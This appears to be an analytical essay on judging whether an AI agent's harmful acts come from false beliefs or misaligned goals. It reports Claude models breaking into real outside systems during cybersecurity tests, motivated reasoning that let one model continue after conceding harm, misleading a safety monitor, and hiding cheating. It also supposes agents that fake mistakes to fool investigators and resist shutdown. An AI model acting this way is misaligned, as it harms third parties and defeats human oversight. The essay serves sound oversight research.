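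The essay describes a rough attempt in which a model must repay a friend after a vacation. The guilty version has secret instructions to send the money to a different account, whose address differs from the friend's by one letter. The innocent version tries to repay the friend, but the researchers have replaced the friend's address with the wrong one throughout its records. Both versions send the money to the same wrong account.

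The innocent model is like Walter if his doctor had lied to him about mud. If an investigator restores the correct address, the innocent model should pay the friend, while the guilty model should keep paying the stranger.

A series of such trials would measure an investigator's reliability. Suppose, for example, that she judged 90% of guilty models and 5% of innocent ones to be guilty. A guilty verdict from her would have a likelihood ratio of 18 to 1. If the prior odds were 99 to 1 in favor of innocence, a model she judged guilty would still have only about a 15% chance of being guilty. A company that thought misalignment was rare would need better investigators, or several who made their mistakes independently.

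The guilty model in this version is a weak stand-in for a model that is actually misaligned. Its bad goal comes only from its instructions, so the researchers have to hide them from investigators, who could otherwise settle the question by reading them. A model that had acquired its goal in training would have no such instructions to find. The most ambitious version the essay suggests is to train models to be covertly misaligned and then try to incriminate them. The researchers would have to make sure that training had produced the goal they intended, and they would face some of the same difficulties as the investigators.

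## How Anthropic revised its explanation of Claude's break-ins

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. It first attributed the break-ins mainly to a false belief on the models' part. Six weeks later, after rerunning the models with altered evidence, it decided that they had reasoned towards convenient conclusions and taken too little care to avoid harm.

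### Two verdicts on the same runs

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to obtain secret information (the flag) from a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. However, they did have access, because Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises had misunderstood each other. The instructions also didn't limit where the models could look. While searching for the flag, three models attacked real systems.

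Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. Claude had believed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise, and Anthropic saw no evidence that any model had a goal of its own.

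This was a reasonable first explanation. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a model that had been told it was in a simulation might well mistake a real website for a good imitation. Lewis's principle allows for false beliefs that come from misleading evidence. But the July report already included a case that was harder to explain this way. Claude Mythos 5 was planning to publish a harmful software package in a public repository, and early in its run it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

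In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

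Anthropic still found no goal beyond the models' assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding another as severe. A search on that scale is less selective than a list of solved puzzles, although Anthropic relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

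### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Mythos 5 published its package, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. To find out whether the model could have recognized that the systems were real, Anthropic showed the tool outputs it had received, one at a time, to separate instances of Mythos 5. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described the output as coming from a real system in about 1% of its actions and as part of the simulation in 72%. In the rest, it didn't address the question.

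The separate instances were in a different position from the original model. They were answering a direct question and had not seen the rest of the run. The original model had been told that it was in a simulation, and it was right to give that some weight. Suppose it started with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each realistic output was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one output the odds would be 49.5 to 1, and "simulation" would still be the sensible answer. After ten independent outputs the odds would be about 0.1 to 1, and its credence in a simulation should have fallen to about 9%. A model that forgot the earlier outputs and weighed each new one against the original 99 to 1 would answer "simulation" every time, a faulty inference that requires no motive.

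Some of Anthropic's other results are harder to explain as forgetfulness. The investigators paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400, even though signs that the systems were real had been accumulating throughout. The model may have treated its own earlier statements as evidence and so become certain that its actions would not affect real systems. The figure rose back to about 40% after software replaced the long record with a summary for the second time, which gives this explanation some support, but it had fallen after the first summary.

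The model also acknowledged harm more often when it was told that its answer would be private, 27% of the time instead of 13%. When it conceded some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was carrying on, in 56% of cases it withdrew the concession and said that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. It had learned nothing new about the target in between and had only been asked to justify itself, which is good evidence that its estimate depended partly on its plan.

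Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with a tool that translates it into English. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the translation described it as real. The translations can contain fabricated content, so Anthropic regards this as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

### Adding evidence and adding instructions

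The investigators then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment hardly changed, at about 45%. In one rerun it said that the repository looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

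Saying that a target *might* be real is a weak admission, though Maria's neighbor would still be troubled if she agreed that there might be no bus on Sundays and kept waiting. The investigators also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Across this decision point and an earlier one combined, it said that they would or might in 17% of reruns with the added evidence and 10% without it, though both figures were very uncertain. So the evidence changed what the model said about the internet much more than what it said about the consequences. If it still expected to harm nobody, it is less surprising that it carried on.

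The problem is the one that Dora's neighbor exploited. Let finishing the task be worth 1 to the model and harming real people cost it H, and let p be its credence that the people are real. Going ahead is worthwhile if

p × H < 1

A model with a credence of 0.05 would go ahead if H were below 20, while one with a credence of 0.8 would go ahead only if H were below 1.25. We therefore can't tell from the model's choice alone whether it thought the harm too unlikely or cared too little about it. Even if its credence really was 5%, the model was not very considerate, because it was willing to run that risk of attacking real people to win an exercise.

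Mythos 5 did respond to unmistakable evidence. In reruns where Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. We would expect this from a model that wanted the flag but was unwilling to attack a target it knew was real. It also suggests that the model would soon look for a reason to regard some other target as fake.

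Reminding the model of the rules usually stopped it at first, but the effect weakened as the model kept working. The investigators inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this was the last thing the model had read, it stopped in 90% of reruns. That fell to 55% when the model had taken one more turn since the message, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started. A false belief doesn't explain the decline very well, since the model could still read the message. A settled indifference to rules doesn't either, since it should have made the reminder useless from the start.

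Anthropic lists weaknesses in each of these methods. A model's chain of thought can leave things out, and its answers depend on how someone phrases the question. Edits can't recreate the original situation perfectly. A rerun also begins with a record of what the model has already done, so the model may misbehave partly because it is continuing its earlier behavior. Language models graded most of the outputs, and people couldn't check all of them. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other.

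### The models that attacked for other reasons

Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company. It concluded that the company was part of the exercise because the company's name was almost the same as the fictional target's and its site was reachable. The model answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorization.

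Anthropic tested which belief mattered by adding different evidence to the run. A record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the share of reruns in which the model acted against the target, which went from 69% to about 67%. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted lowered that share to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading rather than tampering. A note from the operator prohibiting access lowered it to zero.

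Opus 4.7 was therefore mistaken about permission, and correcting the mistake changed what it did. But the mistake was careless, because the model should have checked its authorization before acting. It questioned that authorization in only 1.5% of reruns, yet when the investigators asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none.

The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. When its assigned target went offline, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided it was in a sealed replica. It then broke into another organization's systems. Eventually it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic had taken this as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better.

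The reruns made the model's stopping look more like luck. Restarted from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If the stretches were not independent, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know whether they are independent.

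Even so, this model's beliefs did affect its behavior. It never stopped when the investigators replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. When it had a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always used the command within four turns of finding its target offline. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command didn't work. Neither model seems to have been determined to get the flag no matter what.

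| Model | What it said about its target | What usually failed to stop it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Signs that the internet was real | A plain statement that the host was real |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Proof that the business was real | A note prohibiting access |
| Research model | Simulated, until it recognized a company | The company's real name | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |

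For Mythos 5, the table refers only to the original route. Anthropic's July explanation fits Opus 4.7 best, although that model's false belief was about permission, not a simulation.

### Outside evidence

Independent evidence is valuable because Anthropic was investigating its own products. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and employees for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR report from October, does not present the results of that investigation. It is based only on a report that Anthropic wrote in August, so it provides no independent check on what happened in the break-ins.

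In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code past the maintainer of a public software project, whom it called a "persona". AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

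Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary the model was working from, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue with simulated tools. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. An explicit prohibition had much more effect than these reasons for stopping. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three runs out of 25.

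This is stronger evidence against innocent error than Anthropic's 88%, because the model stated that it would cause harm, not just that the internet might be real. However, the answers and the attacks came from different reruns, and the model may have recognized the harm only when a question prompted it to. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

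The researchers also compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often models used them. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants too. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model they tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers see this as a sign of "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task. The imbalance could be partly an artifact, though, since the maintainer was real and a bad argument is easier to overlook when its conclusion is true.

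A second experiment tested models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it did not try, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas the later Claude Opus 5 mostly said that the attack was out of scope or harmful.

### Convenient beliefs and missing concern

Mythos 5's behavior doesn't fit neatly into either category of model forensics, mistake or misalignment. Mythos 5 usually said there was no harm, but it had seen enough to recognize the harm, and sometimes it did.

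People do this too. A man who wants to drive home after a party may decide that he is sober because he has had only two drinks and the second was small. His goal is ordinary, but his belief is false and rests on a faulty inference, so by definition he has made an error. He wouldn't have made it if his wife had been driving. A motivated belief like this is an error that depends on what the agent wants. If a friend proves to him that he had four drinks, he may find another reason to believe he is sober, such as the large dinner he ate.

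Motivated belief deserves its own category because it responds differently to correction. Maria had nothing invested in the Sunday timetable and gave up her mistake as soon as she heard about it. With a motivated belief, the goal that produced the first excuse can produce another. For example, when investigators showed the research model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it attacked none of the real targets but always began looking for simulated ones.

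The break-ins could still be explained without a motive. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. A person with that history might assume the same. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that nothing was real, and it was right that those episodes were simulated.

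An investigator could separate the two explanations by changing what the model stands to gain while keeping the evidence the same. She could give Mythos 5 the full record of its run, tell it that it already had the flag, and ask whether the target was real. A habit learned from simulations should produce the same answer as before, while a motivated belief should weaken. Anthropic's experiment with the command for quitting came close to this test, but it measured whether the research model quit, not whether its beliefs changed.

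Recklessness that comes from too little concern for harm belongs with odd values rather than with error. A driver who knows he is drunk and doesn't care has no false belief to correct. He has an ordinary goal but lacks a concern that most people have, as Walter would if he knowingly dug up the children's sunflowers.

Complete indifference doesn't fit Mythos 5 either. In a simulated version of the break-ins, Anthropic found that the model took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In those runs, it never reasoned that both the systems and the people were real. A model that didn't care about harming people wouldn't need to persuade itself that the harm wasn't real. The best explanation so far seems to be that Mythos 5 had some concern about harming people, but so little that a poor argument overcame it.

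Training appears to affect this. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic dropped some training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't succeed, because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers dropping them a mistake. A version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic still hasn't found a single root cause. Later Claude models did much better in AISI's scenarios, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real, because those models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment.

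A model's motivated reasoning can mislead an interpreter as well as the model itself. Anthropic ran the record of Mythos 5's break-in through one of its monitors, which uses another Claude model to look for dangerous behavior. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

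## Whether a paperclip maximizer can be told from a mistaken ordinary agent

Nobody knows for certain what Mythos 5 wanted, so nobody can check whether Anthropic's tests gave the right answer. With imaginary agents, we can decide what each one wants and believes, then work out which tests would reveal it. We can use the clip agent and the life agent, which both built the paperclip factory. The clip agent has an odd goal, while the life agent has a good goal and a false belief.

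### Two findings about paperclips

Suppose each agent now runs a workshop and can make either 100 paperclips a day or one dose of medicine that will certainly save a life. The life agent has a credence of 0.9 that each clip saves a tenth of a life and 0.1 that clips save nobody. It expects 100 clips to save 0.9 × 10 = 9 lives, so it makes clips, as does the clip agent.

Researchers then publish trials in which people given paperclips live no longer than people given none. Each result is ten times as likely if paperclips save nobody as if they save lives, so each one divides the life agent's odds that paperclips save lives by ten.

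| Findings so far | Life agent's odds that clips save lives | Expected lives from 100 clips | Lives from medicine | Life agent makes | Clip agent makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 9 | 1 | Clips | Clips |
| 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 4.7 | 1 | Clips | Clips |
| 2 | 0.09 to 1 | 0.83 | 1 | Medicine | Clips |

After one finding, the life agent thinks clips are more likely to be useless than not, but still makes them because a 47% chance of saving ten lives is better than saving one for certain. After two findings, it switches to medicine. The clip agent can read the same trials, fully accept their results and keep making clips.

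An investigator who stopped after one finding would have mistaken the life agent for a paperclip maximizer. Correction is a good test only if it is strong enough to change what a mistaken agent should do, and how strong it must be depends on how much the agent thinks is at stake.

### How stubborn a mistake can be

Making clips is the better choice for the life agent as long as its credence is above 0.1, which means odds of more than 1 to 9. If it starts with odds of O to 1, it will switch after n findings, where n is the smallest number for which

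O / 10ⁿ < 1/9

With starting odds of 9 million to 1, it takes eight findings, because after seven the odds are still 0.9 to 1. An agent that starts out certain will never switch, because no finding can lower a credence of 1.

So an interpreter can always explain a refusal to stop by supposing that the agent started out more confident, but this explanation becomes less likely as the confidence it requires rises. Suppose an engineer starts with odds of 99 to 1 that she is dealing with a life agent. She thinks a life agent has a 90% chance of having started at 9 to 1, a 9% chance of having started at 9 million to 1 and a 1% chance of having started out certain. If the agent is still making clips after two findings, she can rule out a life agent that started at 9 to 1, and her odds fall to 9.9 to 1. If it is still making them after eight, the only life agent it could be is one that started out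 certain, and her odds are about even. A ninth finding would not change her odds, since a certain life agent and a clip agent would both ignore it.

Lewis's principle of fit depends on these responses. As Elliott sets it out, a probability function and a utility function fit an agent only if, whatever evidence the agent received, it would then do what is best according to those utilities and the updated probabilities. So the two agents differ even if they have always made the same choices and no one has tested them, because only one of them would stop if it learned the two findings.

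The principle also prevents the interpreter from inventing a new excuse after each finding. If the life agent ignores the trials because it distrusts the researchers, its probabilities must include that distrust from the start. An agent that thinks the researchers would report failure whether or not clips worked should be unmoved when they report success. If the agent believes the same researchers about the strength of wire, the interpreter has to explain why it distrusts them only about medicine.

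(Lewis's simple version leaves out changes in an agent's basic desires. An interpreter could therefore say that an agent that switched to medicine was really a clip agent that had lost its taste for clips. But it would then be a coincidence that it lost it just when the evidence passed the point at which a life agent would stop.)

### Why certainty is not a charitable explanation

Someone could honestly arrive at odds of 9 million to 1. Suppose the life agent first gave odds of 9 to 10,000 that clips save lives, then read ten forged trials, each ten times as likely if clips work. Its odds would rise by a factor of 10¹⁰, to 9 million to 1. An engineer who found the ten forgeries in the agent's records would have good reason to call the agent mistaken and to expect that eight honest trials would correct it.

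Evidence that is merely unlikely if clips are useless can bring an agent's credence that they are useful ever closer to 1, but can't make the agent certain. In the fuller version of the principle that Elliott describes, an agent's earlier states must also make sense as the same beliefs before the later evidence arrived. So an agent that is certain after reading forged trials must have been certain before it read them.

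To keep attributing a good goal to the agent, the interpreter then has to suppose that it was sure from the start that paperclips save lives. Nobody could have reasoned their way to that belief, so attributing it violates the principle of humanity.

### Looking for evidence and avoiding it

The two agents should also differ in how much they value information. Bostrom gives the usual measure of the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding with it than without it. By this measure, information that could never change an agent's decision is worth nothing to that agent. A trial showing that clips save nobody would not change what the clip agent does, so it would not give up any clips for such a trial.

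If a trial could settle the matter before today's work begins, the life agent would give up one of the day's 100 clips for it, but not two. The agent expects to save 9 lives without the trial and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 with it. If one of the ordinary findings had already made it less sure, it would give up eleven clips.

A lack of curiosity is weaker evidence than it seems, though. The result of one ordinary trial could not change what the life agent makes today, so the agent has no reason to spend resources on one unless it is also considering later decisions. A life agent that was certain of its belief would never spend resources on any trial.

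Hiding evidence is not conclusive either. The clip agent would want to suppress the trials if people who read them might close the workshop. But a life agent with a credence of 0.9 would expect closure to cause nine more deaths a day, so it might suppress them too. Whether the agent reads a trial that nobody else will see is better evidence, because only the life agent has a reason beyond curiosity to read it.

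Bostrom also points out that an agent will routinely revise its instrumental goals as it learns more, but has reason to protect its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Engineers could therefore test the agent by offering to modify it so that it makes clips only when the evidence suggests that they save enough lives. The life agent already follows that policy, so it would lose nothing by accepting, but the clip agent would have reason to refuse. Offering to remove the agent's interest in clips altogether would be a poor test, because the life agent would also object, thinking that the change would kill people.

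### Clips that cost lives

Someone now offers each agent a faster process that makes 100 extra clips a day but gives off fumes that will certainly kill five people. Both agents accept, the life agent because it expects the extra clips to save nine. An agent that wants only to save lives can therefore knowingly kill people for paperclips, and an investigator who saw this might think it proved that the agent was a paperclip maximizer.

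The investigator would do better to offer a deal that kills more people. If the fumes will kill twelve, even a life agent that is certain of its theory should refuse, since it expects 100 clips to save only ten. An agent that accepts can't have the belief the interpreter attributed to it. The interpreter can reply that the agent must expect each clip to save more than a tenth of a life, but the investigator can then offer a deal that kills twenty people, or two hundred. The clip agent will accept every such deal, so eventually the interpreter has to claim that it expects 100 clips to save more people than exist.

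Unlike the trials, this test works on an agent that is certain. But nobody could run it with real people, and an agent that recognized the simulation might reasonably accept every offer.

What the agent does after its supposed purpose is achieved may also help. If clips were meant to cure a disease and the disease has disappeared, a life agent should find something else to do. But continued activity doesn't prove that an agent wants ever more of something. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it might count and inspect them indefinitely, because each check makes it slightly more confident that it has succeeded and there is nothing it would rather do. The life agent might keep working for a similar reason, in case the disease returned. What the agent checks is a better clue, since a life agent should be looking for sick people and a clip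 agent should be counting clips.

### Acting the part of a mistaken agent

So far the clip agent has not tried to hide what it wants. Bostrom warns that an agent with a final goal like this might cooperate with people as long as cooperation served the goal, then abruptly change its behavior when it no longer did. Suppose the clip agent expects that if it ignores two trials, the engineers will close the workshop within a week, and it will make only 700 more clips. If it switches to medicine, it sees a one in a thousand chance that they will eventually trust it with a factory that makes 100 million clips. That chance is worth 100,000 clips on average, so it makes medicine.

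Its behavior now looks just like a mistaken agent's response to correction. To see what this does to the evidence, take the probabilities that the engineer used for the office agent. She thought an agent in error had a 0.02 probability of carrying on after she corrected it, and one with an odd goal had a probability of 0.9. If the agent stops, the likelihood ratio in favor of error is 0.98/0.1, or 9.8 to 1. But suppose that some share of the agents with odd goals imitate mistaken ones perfectly:

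| Share that imitate | If it stops, ratio in favor of error | If it carries on, ratio in favor of an odd goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 23 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.1 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| All | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If some agents with odd goals imitate ordinary agents, good behavior is much weaker evidence that an agent is ordinary but mistaken. Bad behavior is still fairly strong evidence of odd goals unless nearly all agents with such goals are imitators. Repeating the test doesn't fix this. If half of the agents with odd goals are imitators, that half will pass every time, so any number of successes can favor error over odd goals by at most 2 to 1.

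An imitator could also choose which mistake to imitate. If it acted like an agent with starting odds of 9 million to 1, it could keep making clips for six more trials than if it acted like one with starting odds of 9 to 1. It would do best to imitate the mistake that takes the most evidence to correct, as long as its investigators would still find it believable.

To imitate a mistaken agent, a paperclip maximizer must know roughly what such an agent would do and when someone is watching, and it makes fewer clips for as long as it imitates. If it could never safely stop, it would spend its whole existence making medicine. So there must be some situation in which the imitator and the life agent would act differently, such as unsupervised control of a steel industry. Lewis's interpreter knows what the agent would do in that situation, because he knows everything the agent would do. A real investigator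 can't safely create the situation, and she may not be able to fake it convincingly.

### When no behavior would differ

Some pairs of agents would respond alike to every finding. We can rescale the life agent's credences and utilities to get a twin that has a credence of only 0.01 that clips save lives but, if they do, cares almost 900 times as much about a life as the life agent does. Each finding divides both agents' odds by ten, so the twin also makes clips after one finding and medicine after two. The life agent has a false belief, while the twin has an odd goal. Suppose they also match in everything else they would say or do.

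Philosophers disagree about whether anything could then make it true that one agent is mistaken and the other has an odd goal. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which considers whether AI agents can have beliefs and desires, begins with dispositionalism, the view that having these attitudes means having suitable dispositions. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, an agent desires something if it is inclined to do what would usually achieve that thing if its beliefs were true. We can use this definition to work out what an agent wants once we know what it believes. But the definition is satisfied whether we credit the agent with the life agent's belief and a desire to save lives, or with the twin's belief and the twin's odd goal.

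Interpretivists can accept this result. They hold that an agent's attitudes are the ones it has under the best interpretation, so if two interpretations are equally good, there is no further fact about which is right. Some dispositionalists can avoid the result because they think attitudes also involve dispositions to form other mental states or to have conscious experiences. For example, a successful trial might surprise the twin more than the life agent, even if neither showed it.

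Lewis thought there could be a fact about their inner states. Elliott compares his account of beliefs to the measurement of temperature. We choose which numbers to assign, but they correspond to something real inside the object. Similarly, an interpreter assigns beliefs and desires to keep track of inner states and what they cause. If the twin is in a state that makes most agents of its design doubt that clips work, then the twin doubts it too, even though its own behavior would fit confidence equally well. But if every agent of that design were equally ambiguous, only the principles of humanity could decide between the two interpretations, and Lewis accepted that sometimes nothing would.

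An engineer can examine the agent's internals without first settling this dispute. If Lewis is right, she may find out whether the agent has strange goals or is just mistaken. If the interpretivists are right, she has lost some time on a question that has no answer, but she may still learn something about how the agent will behave in situations she can't create.

### Reading beliefs and goals from a network

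The philosopher David Chalmers proposes to make this kind of inspection a research program. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that investigators need to know more than which concepts are active in a network. The concepts of killing and of humans would both be active in a system that planned to kill humans and in one that was reminding itself not to. Investigators also need to know the system's attitude, such as whether it believes that a war has started or has the goal of starting one.

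Chalmers wants engineers to build a "thought logging" system that would list an AI system's goals and judgments as they occur. His example is a chess program whose log lists the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An extended version would also record which attitudes led to which. It would show that the life agent wanted clips because it wanted to save lives and believed clips would save them, whereas no other attitude led to the clip agent's desire for clips.

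When Chalmers reviewed the existing methods in 2025, none could produce such a log. Probes worked well for finding out how a network represented its surroundings. Researchers trained a network to play Othello, then trained probes to tell from its internal activity which squares held black tiles. When they altered the activity to represent a white tile instead, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. But to train the probes, they had to know what was on the board, and nobody has a comparable record of a network's goals. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into millions of simpler features, don't need such a record, but they mostly find concepts. One feature in a Claude model responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying that feature made Claude talk about the bridge obsessively, but this doesn't show that Claude had any goal involving the bridge.

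Reading beliefs might be enough in the workshop, however. As the clip agent reads the trials, its credence that clips save lives should fall or stay low while it keeps making clips. The credence of a life agent that was certain would stay at 1. An engineer who found that the agent kept making clips without believing they save lives could rule out a false belief as the explanation without finding the goal. Reading beliefs would also help with the twins. The agent's choices reveal the product of credence and utility, so even a rough reading of the credence would show which utility went with it.

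This works only if the engineer has found the belief that guides the agent. The agent's network may also represent a claim because the agent is considering it or knows that somebody else believes it.

### How reliable these readings are in late 2026

Anthropic translated Mythos 5's internal activity into words to try to find beliefs that the model doesn't state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how such a tool works. The researchers train one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description should have captured much of that activity.

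Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* presents a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Researchers used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Other methods supported those results. The tool also helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, sometimes even without access to that model's training data. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task, and the descriptions showed it thinking about how to avoid detection. If the descriptions were accurate, the model probably knew that somebody would object, which makes an innocent mistake much less likely.

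However, an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Researchers first train the describing copy on another model's guesses about what a network might be thinking. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which those guesses were entirely implausible. The trained tool reconstructed the activity of a small Qwen model nearly as well as usual, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The two copies can apparently use false sentences as a kind of code. Training on plausible guesses might therefore produce descriptions that are plausible but not much more truthful, and an investigator would find those harder to catch. Neuronpedia, a platform that worked with Anthropic on the tool's release, also warns users about made-up explanations and has asked for better ways to measure reliability.

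Researchers have had some success in finding goals they planted themselves. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), they trained two models to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's account of the planets, or to slip in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They set aside the internal activity that features from other models could explain, and looked for new features in what was left. Some of these were on average 5 to 22 times as active when the model was promoting its assigned subject as when it wasn't. Suppressing them strongly enough stopped the promotion altogether and didn't cause any promotion in ordinary answers.

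Controlling a behavior this well doesn't identify the model's final goal. A model might promote the mousse for its own sake or because it falsely believes that the mousse is good for people, and suppressing the features might stop the promotion in either case. Similarly, an engineer who found and suppressed whatever drove clip-making in the workshop would stop either agent without learning which one she had.

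She could also ask the agent what it wants. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the original Llama 3.3 70B and a version trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers were both asked 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and related behavior. The paper concludes that simple self-reports often have too many errors to be useful in real audits, and that the trained model may be unable to detect its own secret objective. If so, a lie detector could pass a model that sincerely but wrongly denied having one. Similarly, an agent could want paperclips for their own sake and honestly say that it wants to save lives.

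Investigators need interpretability tools more than they did a year ago, because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to building tools for present-day safety work. He says such work increasingly needs interpretability, both to explain misaligned behavior and to catch it as it happens. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

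Some of the newest work still concerns concepts rather than attitudes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to read out the concepts that a model uses partway through its reasoning. In the workshop example, this method would presumably find the concept of paperclips in both agents. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, hopes to train an AI system that could detect whether another model has an objective it wouldn't disclose, but this was still a plan in July. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published on December 2, says of monitoring methods in general that many are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

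As of late 2026, a reading of a model's internals can give an investigator good reason to doubt the model's account of itself, especially if an experiment supports the reading. It can't yet show that the model pursues a goal for its own sake. Researchers could test such readings on two models whose motives they already know, to see how often the readings identify the one with the strange goal.

### When both agents do the same harm

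Each day that either agent makes useless clips, someone who needed the medicine dies, whether the agent loves clips or has a false theory about them. In both cases, the engineers should first take the workshop away from the agent and then investigate. They shouldn't expect the life agent to hand it over more willingly. It thinks nine people a day would die if the workshop closed, so its good intentions give it a strong reason to resist.

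The difference matters when engineers decide what to do next. Two trials are enough to turn an ordinary life agent into a reliable maker of medicine, so engineers who scrapped it would lose a useful machine. If they gave a clip agent the same trials and then gave it back the workshop, they would only have taught it which beliefs to fake. The two agents would also behave differently in other jobs. In an ambulance service, where there are no clips to make, the life agent's mistake would hardly matter. The clip agent would drive carefully only while doing so helped it get more clips, and might sell the ambulances if that stopped being true.

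If the life agent is certain of its belief, this practical advantage mostly disappears, since no trial will change that belief and engineers would have to retrain or replace the agent, as they would a clip agent. But the life agent would still limit what it did for paperclips. It would let at most ten people die for another hundred clips, while the clip agent would let a whole town die for one more clip.
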